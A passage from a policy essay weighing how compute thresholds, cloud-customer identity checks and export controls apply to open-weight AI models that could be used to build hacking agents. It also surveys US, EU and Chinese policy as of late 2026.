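SERA's $2,000 run is far below every threshold, even counting the computing used to produce its data. SB 1047 wouldn't have applied to SERA at any budget, because its base model was too small for the bill to cover. Training GLM-5's base model took about a fifteenth of 10^26 operations, so a successor that can build working attacks on Firefox might also have fallen outside the bill, unless its later training used an enormous amount of computing.

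The European rule does cover some builders. By Cursor's account, it used about three times as much compute on Composer 2 as Moonshot had used on the base model. This is well above the one-third threshold, so Cursor would count as the provider of the modified model if it offered Composer 2 in the EU. That seems sensible for a company with customers and a legal department. But a relative threshold oddly allows far more training on a large, capable model than on a small, weak one before any duty applies.

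Lowering the thresholds wouldn't solve the problem. A threshold set at SERA's level would apply to thousands of students and small companies, and criminals would ignore it. Many improvements to agents also need no training. The Princeton agent gained most from revising its task description after a failure, and the attackers in Taiwan built their system around free harnesses. Training-compute thresholds therefore suit companies that make products but are a poor way to find people who build agents for crime.

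### Checks on cloud customers

Anyone who needs more than a desktop must usually rent chips or pay a provider, so another proposal would require the companies selling these services to check their customers, as banks do. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and report when one trained a large AI model with potential for malicious hacking. President Biden's 2023 order on AI had provisionally set the reporting threshold at 10^26 operations, about 145,000 times SERA's run. The Biden administration left office without finalizing the rule.

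The reporting requirement in that proposal was aimed at foreign companies or states training frontier models and would have missed every small builder described here. The identity checks could have applied to a customer who rents one server for two days to run GLM-5.3. Such a customer looks ordinary, so the cloud company could seldom stop an attack beforehand. But investigators would have a name to start from afterwards, and running a campaign for weeks would be riskier.

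Attackers can get around identity checks. The labs that Anthropic accused of copying Claude used resellers with thousands of fraudulent accounts. Others could use stolen accounts, servers in countries without such rules, or their own hardware. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) still recommends relying on the firms that provide access to models rather than on export controls. This seems right for attacks that need many agents at once, because almost nobody can run that many at home. Hosting companies can watch for signs of attack whichever model the customer uses.

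Similar checks on downloads would have much greater drawbacks. Just Security argues that export controls on open models would force developers to vet everyone who wants the weights, which would end open access while doing little about misuse inside the United States. Export controls would also have little effect on models that are already published. Jyn expects that if the US and Europe banned hosting GLM-5.3 Flash, copies would reappear on file-sharing sites, and another lab would eventually release something equally capable. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, agrees that developers lose control of a model once they publish it, but thinks export controls can still work at the right chokepoints.

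### What open weights offer in return

Rules that stopped open releases would also deprive defenders of tools like GLM-5.2, which Hugging Face used to investigate its break-in. In its policy, DeepSeek similarly counts local use by defenders and new safety tools as benefits to weigh against misuse.

Open weights also let outsiders check a developer's claims. Concordia AI could compare a DeepSeek model with and without its filters, and the Princeton team could retrain Qwen to measure how an attacker might improve it. With a closed model, researchers depend on the developer for this kind of access. Much of what researchers know about the risk of small agents comes from models that anyone can download.

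Restricting open-weight models would also have an economic cost. AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026) reports that Airbnb uses Alibaba's Qwen for customer service, and that Thomson Reuters runs a substantially retrained version of Qwen entirely on its own infrastructure. In October, the three most used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were all Chinese. The total economic benefit of open-weight models is hard to estimate. Özcan and colleagues cite a study that credits open-source software with about 2.2% of GDP in the long run, but acknowledge that there is little research on open-weight models.

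These benefits are a strong reason not to restrict ordinary models, but a weaker reason to publish every new model immediately. A company that wants cheap customer service doesn't need the newest model's ability to build exploits. Özcan and colleagues therefore propose tiers in which release depends on demonstrated safety, and suggest that some weights might eventually go only to verified users for approved purposes. They note, however, that nothing now prevents one company from publishing a model that another considers too dangerous.

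### American, European and Chinese policy in late 2026

At the beginning of December, the US government had no general restriction on open-weight models. In August, the White House had shown companies a framework for its main testing scheme, under which developers of closed models with leading hacking abilities would voluntarily submit them for testing before release. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) reports that American open-weight models were exempt at first but might be included if their abilities improved sharply. In October, Conner noted in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) that the government still hadn't published the framework, so outsiders could not be sure which models it covered.

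US officials are more concerned about dependence on Chinese open-weight models and copying of American technology than about home-made agents. AsiaOne reports that in November officials were considering making American companies disclose their use of Chinese models, hoping to discourage it without a formal restriction. A disclosure rule for companies would not stop an attacker from using a model such as GLM-5.3. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said in July that the government could sanction Chinese companies found guilty of stealing technology through distillation. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) found that by mid-October no Chinese company had been put on the main US trade blacklist for doing so.

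American industry mostly opposes broad limits. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other organisations signed a letter against them, according to Lawfare. The Business Software Alliance made a similar appeal, stressing lower costs (Dille, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*, December 2, 2026). Many of these companies use open models or sell the chips that run them, so they have a financial interest in the outcome.

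The EU has the most detailed binding rules. The AI Act exempts open-weight models from some documentation duties unless they pose systemic risk, which the Act presumes when training takes more than 10^25 operations. Training GLM-5's base model took about two thirds of that. Further training counts towards the total, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold. Özcan and colleagues explain that, for open-weight models, the voluntary code accompanying the Act focuses on safeguards before release and on informing those who build on the model, because developers can hardly monitor open weights afterwards. Neither the Act nor the code withdraws a model that people outside the EU have already published.

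China's decisions matter most because its labs publish most of the strongest open-weight models. President Xi Jinping called for open source in July, but Webster (2026) notes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Xi also demanded security and control in the same speech. On October 16, two ministries proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including large language models and agents. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that open-source releases would get licences automatically and that the rules would not cover foreigners' use of Chinese models through apps and interfaces. Public comment on the proposal closed on November 15.

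The automatic licence keeps the supply of models open for now, but it also gives Beijing a procedure it could tighten later. The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) takes the proposal as a sign that Beijing can stop the release of models abroad if it chooses. If it did, open-weight models would probably fall further behind closed ones, and defenders would have more time to prepare than any American or European rule now gives them. Researchers and small companies would lose their best source of new models, but they would keep the ones they had already downloaded.
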